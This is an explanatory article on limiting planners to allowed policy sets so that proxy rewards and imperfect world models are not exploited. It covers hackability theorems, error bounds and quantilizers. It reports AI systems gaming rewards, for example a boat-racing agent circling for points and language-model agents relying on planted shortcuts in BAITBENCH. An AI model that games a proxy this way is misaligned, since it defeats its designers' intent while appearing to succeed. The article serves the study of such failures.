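# Restricting a planner to policies that serve the intent of a proxy reward and work in the real world

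## What can go wrong when a planner searches every policy

In artificial intelligence, a planner is any procedure that searches for a policy that earns a high score. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a plan is the behaviour a policy produces from a given start. Some planners search at run time, trying out sequences of actions in a simulator before the machine moves. Others search beforehand by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its policy over many trials towards whatever has earned reward. The score comes from a reward function, which a person writes or a program learns from human judgements. Unless the machine practises in the real world, its planner also needs a world model, which is a simulator or learned predictor of what each action will lead to.

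Rewards and world models are both approximations, and a planner that can choose any policy will pick the one with the highest score even when that score is wrong. That policy may satisfy the written reward while defeating its purpose, or it may work only in the simulator. One remedy is to restrict the planner to an allowed set of policies. Researchers have proposed several ways to define that set, but they disagree about whether the restriction holds when the search is powerful, how much it reduces performance, and whether it would be better to fix the reward or the model instead.

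### Return and occupancy

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later reward count for less. For a delivery robot, a state might be its position and whether it still carries the parcel, and an action might be moving one step north. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

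The return of a policy is the discounted reward it can expect to collect. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it in a normalised form:

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × expected value of [R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the discount weights add up to one. With γ = 0.9, the first step has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09, the third 0.081, and so on.

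Adding up those weights by place instead of by time gives the occupancy measure μ(s, a), the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. A robot that spends its first step at the depot and every later step at the customer's door has an occupancy of 0.1 at the depot and 0.9 at the door. The return then becomes a weighted sum over all pairs of state and action:

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

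If the depot earns 0 and the door earns 10, the return is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) omits the factor 1 − γ and uses discounted visit counts. This multiplies every return by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

The reward function enters the weighted sum only through R, and the workings of the environment enter only through μ. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses this separation to write planning as a linear program. The program finds the visit counts that maximize the weighted sum, subject to one balance equation per state, which requires visits to the state to equal the discounted flow into it, plus one if it is the starting state. The reward appears in the objective and the transition probabilities in the balance equations. A restriction can be added as another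 equation, for instance that visits to a certain flower bed must equal zero.

### A wrong reward and a wrong world model

When the reward function R is wrong, the machine does what the planner predicted, but the result is still bad. Designers rarely have the true reward, the score that would express what they want, so the planner uses a proxy reward that only approximates it. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers true reward.

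In the standard example, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward (recounted in Dharna, Lu and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way*, 2026). The game gives points for hitting targets along the course as well as for racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, while catching fire, ramming other boats and never finishing the course. Proxies can also fail in less dramatic ways. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes proxies that include every relevant goal but weight them wrongly, and one for a pandemic simulator that omits the political cost of restrictions.

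Language-model agents do the same thing in ordinary technical work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had judges decide whether each agent's final solution relied on one. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of shortcut use, 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, 76.1%; newer models have since succeeded both. Five of the seven agents exceeded 50%. The rate also ranged from 16.3% to 82.5% depending on the kind of task, so no single figure describes how prone an agent is to hacking.

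When the error lies in μ, the reward may be good, but the machine never reaches the states that would earn it. Model exploitation means choosing a policy that looks good only because the world model is wrong about it. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early, clear example. A small controller was trained entirely inside a learned model of a Doom level in which the player must dodge fireballs, and was scored by the number of time steps it survived. With the model's randomness turned almost off, the simulated monsters never shot. The controller averaged 2,086 steps in the model, out of a possible 2,100, but only 193 in the real game, where a random policy averaged 210. Adding randomness made the simulated game harder but improved the real result. The controller then averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, so training inside a learned model can work. The first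 controller failed because its model had an error that the search could exploit.

Current world models also have such gaps. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested DINO-WM, a published model that predicts the features of future camera images, on steering through a door between two rooms. The planner drew 300 action sequences per round, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and drew the next round from a distribution fitted to those. The researchers carried out its plan after every round. The success rate reached 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. In one case the model predicted that the plan would reach the goal, but it ended on the wrong side of the wall.

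This happens because the planner selects the plans that the model rates best. Some of these plans are good, but the model rates others too highly, and a longer search can turn up more of these mistakes. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the planner ended its search by failing 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it lost 8% or less. On the two-room task, the failing plans also exploited wrong position labels in the training data, which better data would correct.

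The two failures can be hard to tell apart. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, agents in a StarCraft II combat exercise learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well for them. The researchers changed the boundary rules, so the case counts as a flaw in the environment, but it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if they had penalized the agents for leaving.

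### Four routes for a delivery robot

In an invented example of how the failures interact, a robot must carry a parcel across a housing estate, and its planner can choose from four routes.

| Route | Return the planner predicts | True return when the robot tries it |
|---|---|---|
| A: the trusted route | 5 | 5 |
| B: a faster route | 7 | 7 |
| C: across a flower bed | 9 | −10 |
| D: through a wall missing from the map | 10 | 0 |

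The robot can drive route C, but C runs through flowers that the written reward leaves out. Route D would be acceptable if it existed, but a wall blocks the way. A planner that searches every policy picks D, and the robot stops at the wall.

Fixing only the reward or only the map leaves the other fault in place. With the true reward and the old map, the planner still picks D. With a corrected map and the old reward, it picks C, which is worse than failing to arrive. Using only one limit on the search also leaves a fault in place. If the planner can choose only from feasible policies, meaning those the robot can carry out with roughly the predicted results, it picks C. If it can choose only from policies that fit the designer's intent, it picks D. With both limits, it picks B.

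The shared problem is to maximise the proxy return J(π, proxy) over the policies π that both fit the intent and are feasible. A designer would need the true reward to identify exactly which policies fit the intent, and a correct world model to identify which are feasible. A designer who had both would not need the restriction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the general situation as a designer whose exact preferences are hard to specify and an agent that does not at first know its true environment. Every practical method therefore uses a stand-in for one set of policies or the other, and the stand-in can be wrong.

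Whether a case counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Routes B and C are such a pair. They also proved that such pairs are very hard to avoid in large sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation in the same way, but with two transition models instead of two rewards. Route D, for example, beats B on the map but loses to it on the ground. Laidlaw and colleagues instead say that hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a reasonable proxy earns less true return than a trusted base policy. Route C earns less than route A, the base policy, so it counts as reward hacking under both definitions. A fifth route with a predicted return of 8 and a true return of 6 would form a hackable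 pair with B, but it would not count as hacking under Laidlaw's definition because it would still beat A.

### What a restriction costs

A restriction can also be too tight. If the planner may use only route A, the robot arrives safely with a return of 5 when it could have had 7. The loss from a restriction is the highest true return of any feasible policy minus the highest true return of any feasible policy in the allowed set, which here is 7 − 5 = 2. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) similarly subtracts the value of the best rule in a restricted class from that of the unrestricted optimum. The robot's loss is measured against feasible policies because no robot could collect the return of 10 predicted for route D. Using that 10 would make the loss look like 5.

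A restriction that keeps the best policy can still let the planner choose a bad one. The feasibility limit on its own loses nothing by this measure, since B stays in the allowed set, but the planner picks C. A restriction can fail by excluding a good policy or by admitting a bad one, and loosening it to fix the first fault risks the second. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the best attainable proxy score can never fall as the allowed set widens, because every earlier option remains open. The true return of the planner's choice can fall. If the designer admits the four routes one at a time, the proxy return of the planner's choice goes 5, 7, 9, 10, which looks like steady progress, while its true return goes 5, 7, −10, 0.

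Nobody knows the values in the true column outside an invented example. Researchers measure the loss of true reward in test environments, where they write the true reward themselves and hide it from the planner. The results apply to real deployments only to the extent that the test environments resemble them.

### Bans, penalties and checks at run time

Designers can impose a limit in three ways, and the choice affects what the limit guarantees.

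A hard restriction removes policies from the search. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) states its goal this way, as finding the highest return within a set of safe policies. Because of noise and uncertainty about the dynamics, "safe" here can only mean safe with high probability.

A penalty leaves every policy available and lowers the scores of the unwelcome ones, but it can be too small to change the planner's choice. With the map corrected, a penalty of 1 for crossing the flower bed leaves route C with a score of 8, still ahead of B. A penalty of 3 lowers C's score to 6, and the planner switches to B. Setting the penalty requires some idea of how much proxy return a bad policy might achieve, which is hard to know before the search has found that policy.

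A run-time check intervenes while the machine acts and leaves the search unchanged. For example, the robot sets off on route D, a sensor detects the wall, and a fallback rule takes over. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared such an override with a penalty based on the same safety test. The override produced no hard violations, by construction, while the penalty left violations of up to 35.4% on a simulated quadrotor, even at the best point in training. This result favours overrides when the safety test is sound. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that a hard filter is not necessarily safer when the program has learned the test imperfectly from data.

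In *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trained robot policy runs until a monitor detects that it has stopped making progress. A planner then uses a world model to search for a short correction, sampling near the action the policy proposed, and hands control back to the policy. Average success on ten simulated manipulation tasks rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The paper reports that sampling near the policy's action reduced model exploitation but did not eliminate it.

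### The approaches

The methods differ mainly in what they use in place of the two unknown sets. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise policies whose occupancies depart from those of a trusted reference policy, and tested this on traffic control and glucose monitoring, among other tasks. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and plan cautiously elsewhere. Mechergui and Sreedharan infer which states the designer expected the machine to reach or avoid, then plan for those outcomes using the machine's real abilities. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) covers methods in which the designer writes limits as explicit constraints. Tian and colleagues penalise plans whose actions do not match the movements the world model forecasts,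 to keep to plans whose outcomes the model can predict reliably. The main alternative is to correct the faulty part, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes for the proxy reward.

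## Whether narrowing the set of policies can make a proxy safe

Ideally, a planner would be restricted to a set of policies in which a higher proxy return never came with a lower true return. It could then search that set without limit. Skalse and colleagues worked out which sets of policies make this possible for an imperfect reward, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines the same question for an imperfect world model. The sets that planners normally search almost never qualify. But both results concern only whether the set contains a pair of policies where the one with the higher proxy return has the lower true return. A planner may never encounter such a pair, or the resulting loss in true return may be small.

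### Proxies that only create ties

In symbols, a true reward R and a proxy R′ are hackable on a set of policies if, for some π₁ and π₂ in it,

J(π₁, R′) > J(π₂, R′) and J(π₁, R) < J(π₂, R).

Both inequalities are strict, so an unhackable proxy may give equal returns to two policies whose true returns differ. Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A reward is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set earns the same return, which gives the planner no basis for choosing among them. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, and a designer with such a proxy has in effect already written down the true reward. A useful simplification must be neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

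Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen creates ties but doesn't reverse any ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Small changes in the true values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen.

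The safety of these proxies depends on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it uncleaned. If it can also decide at random whether to clean, the proxy that omits the kitchen becomes hackable. Under that proxy, cleaning the attic with probability one half earns 0.5 and cleaning the kitchen for certain earns 0, but the true returns are 0.5 and 1, so the order reverses.

### Large sets and finite sets

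The coin toss is an instance of a general theorem. If a set of policies contains an open subset, every pair of rewards that is non-trivial and non-equivalent on the set is hackable. A set contains an open subset if it includes a policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any direction, without taking the policy out of the set. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does any neighbourhood around a trusted policy, however small. Staying close to trusted behaviour therefore cannot by itself rule out every inversion.

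The proof relies on the return being a weighted sum of occupancies. In the space of occupancies, policies with the same return under a given reward lie on a flat surface, so each policy lies on two surfaces, one for each reward. If the surfaces cross, some small step from the policy raises one return and lowers the other. Because the set of allowed policies is open there, the step leads to another allowed policy, and the two policies form a hackable pair. If the surfaces coincide, the same policies tie under both rewards, and by linearity this holds across the whole set. The rewards must then either be equivalent or order the policies in reverse.

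Admitting only policies that score well does not make a proxy safe either, even though a good planner would never choose the others, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best return contain an open subset. So do the nearly deterministic policies, which in each state give one action a probability at or above some fixed threshold below 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved, however, that for any reward on a finite set of policies there is another reward that is non-trivial, not equivalent to the first, and unhackable with it. To find one, they gradually turn the first reward into its opposite. Along the way, the strict ranking of some pair of policies must reverse, and it must pass through a tie first. The reward at the first such tie makes some policies equal that the original reward ranked differently, but it doesn't reverse any rankings. The theorem covers the deterministic policies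 of any environment with finitely many states and actions.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. The visit counts of two policies always do, and a second reward can only rank the two in the same order (equivalent), in the opposite order (hackable) or as a tie (trivial). The correction is minor, because three policies whose visit counts form a triangle are enough to satisfy the condition.

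The finite-set theorem shows that a safe proxy exists, but it constructs that proxy from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have. A proxy that someone has already written may still be hackable on the same finite set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* narrows the set to just two policies, the one that optimises the repaired proxy and a reference policy. It proves, under the conditions of its main theorem, that the repaired proxy and the true reward do not rank these two in opposite orders. This protects the designer from ending up with a policy worse than the reference policy, but the designer may still miss a much better one.

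### The same result for world models

Exploitable transition models are defined in the same way as hackable rewards, but the proof for hackable rewards does not carry over. The flat surfaces in that proof become curved, because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. Changing one probability alters the chance of reaching every later state.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses an argument about gradients. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it has a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy raise the return fastest. Each policy has two gradients, one for each world model. Unless they point the same way, some small change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, and the policies before and after that change form an inversion.

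An inversion can be avoided only if the gradients of the two return functions point the same way throughout the open subset. But the return functions are ratios of polynomials, so their behaviour in a small region determines their behaviour everywhere. Agreement in the subset would therefore extend to all policies, making the two models equivalent. Any two non-trivial, non-equivalent models therefore have an inversion on any set of policies that contains an open subset, including the sets of near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies. The argument does not depend on why the two return functions differ, so the result for rewards follows as a special case.

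The paper has no counterpart to Skalse and colleagues' guarantee for finite sets. It gives a counterexample with two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and the third earns the reward in only one of the states. The three returns have the same order whatever the transition probabilities, so all models are equivalent and the guarantee fails. The paper concludes that exploitation persists in finite sets, but this example is harmless because no world model could mislead a planner choosing among these three policies. A general condition for safety on finite sets remains an open question.

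Restricting the planner to a finite set of policies helps if the model is accurate enough. If the model's prediction for each policy is off by at most B, and the true returns of any two policies differ by more than 2B, the model will rank them all correctly. The ranking can also be correct when errors are larger. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a world model that ranked eight robot policies in the same order as a standard simulator. The three best had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85%, closer together than the model's largest error of about 7 percentage points. A second world model underestimated those three by 12 to 18 points and put several of the eight in the wrong order.

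### Ignoring small inversions

Many inversions are too small to matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a weaker property. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies has an inversion with both return gaps greater than ε. In the delivery example, route D beats B by 3 on the map and loses to B by 7 on the ground, so the map is ε-exploitable for any ε below 3.

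The paper then derives how far ahead a planner can look before such an inversion becomes possible. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and omits the factor 1 − γ from the return. The highest possible return is then 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that count. The model error δ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. No inversion larger than ε can occur, on any set of policies, if the effective horizon is at most

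H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. The model has to become a hundred times more accurate for the planner to look about ten times further ahead.

The trade-off between error and horizon looks worse than it is because a tolerance of 1 is 1/11 of the highest possible return at the shorter horizon but only 1/101 at the longer one. If the designer instead tolerates 1/11 of the highest possible return in both cases, the same derivation gives a safe horizon of 1 + 0.1/δ, so an error of 0.0001 allows a horizon of 1,001.

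The formula comes from a bound on prediction error that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved by tracking how much the predicted and real distributions over states overlap. At each step they keep at least a share 1 − δ of their overlap. Adding up the resulting errors over an effective horizon h gives a largest possible error for any policy of

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

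An earlier version of the bound added a new error at every step without a cap, so the total misplaced probability could exceed 1. With δ = 0.01 and h = 101, the old bound on the error was 101, the entire range of returns, while the new bound is 50.5. An inversion with both gaps above ε requires a prediction error above ε for at least one of the two policies. The safe horizon is the value of h at which B equals ε.

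A small example shows that the worst case can happen. A machine earns a reward of 1 per step until it enters a state that gives no reward forever. One action is safe and the other carries a 1% risk of entering that state at each step, but the model swaps the two, so a planner that uses the model chooses the risky action. At an effective horizon of 11, the planner earns 10 instead of the 11 it would earn from the safe action. At a horizon of 101, it earns 50.5 instead of 101, although the model is just as accurate as before.

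In other cases the bound is very loose. The paper compared several pairs of models at a horizon of 10 on a simple family of policies. One pair, with δ = 0.14, had no inversion, though the bound allowed one of up to 5.58. For another, with δ = 0.64, the largest inversion was 4.35 and the bound was 8.52. Since δ is set by the worst state and action, a single serious mistake in the model is enough to make the guarantee very weak. The delivery robot's map shows an open path where there is a wall, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is 2 steps, even for policies that never go near the wall.

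The definition of ε-exploitability also misses some harmful cases because both differences must exceed ε. At ε = 1, it would not count a route that looks 0.5 better than route B on the map but actually earns 17 less, even though a planner would still choose it. The safe horizon limits the loss in these cases because it limits the prediction error for every policy. Lobel and Parr show that a planner that takes the model's best policy then loses at most twice the error bound compared with the true best policy, since the model can overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one, each by up to the bound. Within the safe horizon, the loss is at most 2ε.

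### Whether a search meets a bad comparison

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, because their definition ignores how likely a search is to find the policies that make a reward hackable. For example, a policy that solves climate change but washes dishes badly is enough to make a dishwashing reward hackable, but a robot learning to wash dishes will not find that policy.

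In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true return. They generated 30,400 cases in small grid worlds, trees and random environments, drew true rewards at random, and made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second random one. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true return rose and later fell in 19.3% of the cases, although most proxies of this kind are hackable on the full set of policies. Rewards that people write are not random, so this figure does not estimate how often real systems fail. It does show that a hackable proxy can often be fully optimised without a drop in true return.

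The paper also explains the drops geometrically. The occupancies of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A search that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible first moves in a straight line, and the true return rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the search hits a face, it has to turn, and each turn may lead it in a direction that lowers the true return. This risk is lower when the angle is smaller. A designer who knows an upper limit on the angle can stop the search before a harmful turn becomes possible, but this gives up some of the return.

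Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for one common case, the training of language models on automatic checks such as software tests. Let p be the share of answers that pass the check and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. The proxy return is p and the true return is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 while q grows from 0.1 to 0.3, the proxy improves but the share of correct answers falls from 0.45 to 0.42. In their idealised model, training produces a hackable pair exactly when, at some moment, the loss from a growing q outweighs the gain from a growing p. They also prove that the training record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so someone who sees only the check's results cannot tell whether training has produced such a pair.

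When the proxy is a world model, its safety depends largely on whether the planner chooses from a fixed list of policies or keeps improving them inside the model. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, trained 45 policies for each of two simulated tasks, walking and running, and ranked them with a learned model. The model misordered about 2% of the pairs on the running task and 10% on the walking task. The ranking can be this good because only the difference between the model's errors on two policies affects their comparison, so a model that underrates every policy equally still ranks them correctly.

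They then took ten policies per task and optimised each for 500 more steps against the frozen model. This produced inversions in 30% of cases on the running task and 20% on the walking task. One policy's return in the environment fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while its predicted return rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9. On average, however, predicted returns also fell, but by less than the real ones. Much of the damage therefore came from the model failing to detect that the policies had got worse, rather than from the search finding places where the model overestimated returns.

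### Limiting the loss instead

The inversion theorems do not rule out the more modest aim of limiting the harm that inversions do. John Wentworth set out the basic argument in a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the blog post that announced the paper by Karwowski and colleagues. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, optimising it loses at most 2ε of true value, however many inversions it contains. Wentworth thinks the real trouble is proxies that fail completely outside familiar conditions, as when British officials paid for dead snakes and people began to farm them.

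Likewise, if the predicted proxy return of every policy in an allowed set is within e of its true return, the true return of the planner's choice is within 2e of the best in the set. The planner's total loss is then at most 2e plus the difference in true return between the best policy overall and the best policy in the set. A restriction can therefore make a proxy safe in a useful sense without removing all the inversions, provided it excludes the policies for which the proxy or the model is badly wrong. In the delivery example, a set that contains only routes A and B has e = 0. Adding route C raises e to 19, because the planner predicts a return of 9 for C, but its true return is −10.

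A designer can also apply such a limit to a single decision. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a world model's average accuracy is a poor guide to when a planner should rely on it. An arbitrarily small model error can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions, while a model that is completely wrong about some transitions can still give every policy its exact value. The paper's planner therefore departs from a reference policy only when the predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the errors that affect that comparison. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, average success on three tests of software-tool use was 63.5% without a world model, 50.8% when the agent always followed the world model, and 91.6% under this rule.

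All of these guarantees need an estimate of the error, which the planner's own predictions do not provide. For world models, some methods estimate where the model is unreliable and penalise plans that go there. For rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues consider unhackability too restrictive and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under a trusted policy.

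## The case for staying close to trusted behaviour

A designer chooses a proxy because it tracks the goal over behaviour the designer already knows. An engineer who rewards automated cars for high average speed is thinking of ordinary driving, where higher speeds go with shorter journey times. That link may fail when a car does something drivers never do. Advocates of staying close to trusted behaviour conclude that a planner should rely on the proxy only where people had grounds for choosing it. They supply a reference policy, such as human behaviour or a program's imitation of it, and let the planner seek proxy reward only among policies that resemble the reference policy.

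Staying close to trusted behaviour cannot rule out every inversion, so its advocates prove limits on how much true return the planner can lose. Those limits depend on what they assume about the proxy's errors.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made an early formal proposal of this kind, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would take the action with the highest proxy return. A quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy return, keeps the top share q of the reference distribution, and draws an action at random from that share. It imitates the reference policy when q = 1, and as q approaches zero, its choice tends towards the highest-scoring action that the reference policy ever takes.

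Suppose human couriers on the housing estate made 1,000 trips, with 900 on route A, 99 on route B and one on route C, which crosses the flower bed. Nobody drove route D, because of the wall. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from the 100 trips with the highest predicted return, the one on C and the 99 on B.

| q | Chance of crossing the flower bed | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
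| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 5.20 | 5.18 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 7.02 | 6.83 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 7.20 | 5.30 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 9.00 | −10.00 |

Moderate selection beats both imitation and full optimisation. The quantilizer never chooses Route D, because it gives zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the reference policy. A reference policy built from recorded behaviour therefore also excludes plans that exist only on the map.

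The guarantee follows from a cap on probabilities. A quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the reference policy does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. If trusted behaviour causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 100. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's result in terms of return. If k is the expected harm that the proxy leaves out under the reference policy, then

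expected true return ≥ expected proxy return − k/q.

The couriers took route C once in 1,000 trips, and the proxy overrates it by 19, so k = 19/1,000 = 0.019. With q = 0.1, the guarantee is 7.02 − 0.019/0.1 = 6.83. This equals the true return in the table because all the hidden harm lies in the top-ranked trip, which is the worst case.

This works even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the point with a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody knows which apple is rotten. But the paper also asks how a designer would estimate the expected error and decide how much risk to accept. The right q depends on these two quantities, which the theorem doesn't provide.

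Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better worst case under the same assumptions, and that if a strategy ever takes an action outside the reference distribution, its return can be arbitrarily low. These assumptions are demanding, and the first is that trusted behaviour does little of the harm that the proxy omits. *When to use quantilization* defends this by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. This is plausible if the teacher is careful, but less so if the teacher has stopped noticing a bad habit.

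The second assumption is that the proxy leaves out only harms. Carey shows that if it can also leave out benefits worth up to c per action, the guaranteed return falls by a further (1 − q)c/q, which is 99c at q = 0.01. This is because omitted benefits may have been offsetting omitted harms in the reference behaviour, and the quantilizer may select the harms without the benefits. If the omitted harms and benefits have no limit, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

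Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. A car had to reach a finish line but earned proxy reward for being far to the right, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned proxy reward for leaning, and a pinball player could run up its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, quantilizers achieved more true reward than reinforcement learning trained on the proxy. The quantilizer with q = 0.01, which keeps about 38 of 3,835 demonstrations, clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, and not strictly even there, because the programs learned from a sample of demonstrations and only approximated the distribution they were meant to follow.

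If a machine quantilizes each step of a plan separately with q = 0.1, a sequence of five actions can become 100,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. Vanessa Kosoy's version for finite Markov decision processes works with whole policies instead, and represents the unknown harm as an unknown penalty in the reward function. The resulting policy can choose each action from the current state alone. An algorithm can find it in polynomial time, so quantilizing a long plan is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. Carey notes that other researchers independently arrived at quantilization as a way to plan with a learned world model, with the model's predicted return as the proxy.

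### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Quantilizers rely on a limit to the average harm that the proxy omits. Laidlaw and colleagues instead start from how well the proxy tracks the true reward under the reference policy. They wanted a definition of reward hacking that excludes absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Maximising that function would lower the true reward, but nobody would propose it as a proxy. They also found that real proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so a definition cannot require the error to be small everywhere.

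Their condition standardises the proxy and true rewards of each state-action pair by subtracting each reward's average under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation there. The proxy is r-correlated if the product of the two standardised rewards, averaged over the reference policy's occupancy, equals r, with r above zero. The condition does not limit the proxy's error on state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits.

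Learned rewards can meet the condition too. If a reward model's mean squared error on reference behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, then the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of a tenth of the variance gives a correlation of at least 0.9.

If we treat each of the 1,000 courier trips as a single choice, the correlation r between the proxy and the true return is about 0.64. It is below 1 only because of the one trip across the flower bed, since the two agree exactly on the other 999. A designer whose records missed that trip would measure a perfect correlation.

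### A lower bound on true improvement

The main theorem turns the correlation into a guarantee. Measure the gain in proxy return over the reference policy in standard deviations of the proxy reward, and the gain in true return in standard deviations of the true reward. Then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the squared difference between the policies' occupancies divided by the reference policy's occupancy. Shifting time to pairs that the reference policy rarely visits increases χ² sharply, because the divisor is small. If the new policy visits any pair that the reference policy never visits, χ² is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

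The proof uses P − rT, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. Under the reference policy, its average is zero and its variance is 1 − r². A new policy can raise this average only by shifting occupancy towards places where P − rT is high. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the increase is at most the standard deviation of P − rT multiplied by the size of the shift, or √(1 − r²) × √χ². The proxy gain can therefore exceed r times the true gain by at most this amount, and rearranging gives the bound.

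The delivery robot shows how this separates a good departure from a bad one. Always taking route B gives a proxy gain of 2.95 standard deviations, a χ² of 9.1 and a subtracted term of 2.32. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.76 in the original units, and the actual gain is 1.82. Always taking route C gives a larger proxy gain, 6.23, but its χ² is 999 and its subtracted term is 24.3. A planner that maximises the difference chooses B over C without any information about flowers.

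Dropping the constants leaves the objective that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, which is to maximise

J(π, proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty. For a weakly correlated one, λ approaches σ.

A better proxy allows a larger guaranteed true gain at the same distance from the reference policy, despite the division by r. Proxy gain can never exceed √χ² standard deviations, so the guaranteed true gain can be at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². This factor rises from 0.27 at r = 0.5 to 0.63 at r = 0.9.

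Maximising the bound prevents loss more reliably than it produces improvement. The reference policy scores zero on the bound, so a planner that maximises the bound exactly, with the right r, cannot do worse than the reference policy. But for every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy beats the reference on both rewards and the bound never rises above zero. For every such r, they also construct an environment where maximising the bound finds the best policy. A policy that beats the reference can still fall well short of the best possible return, unless the reference was already close to it.

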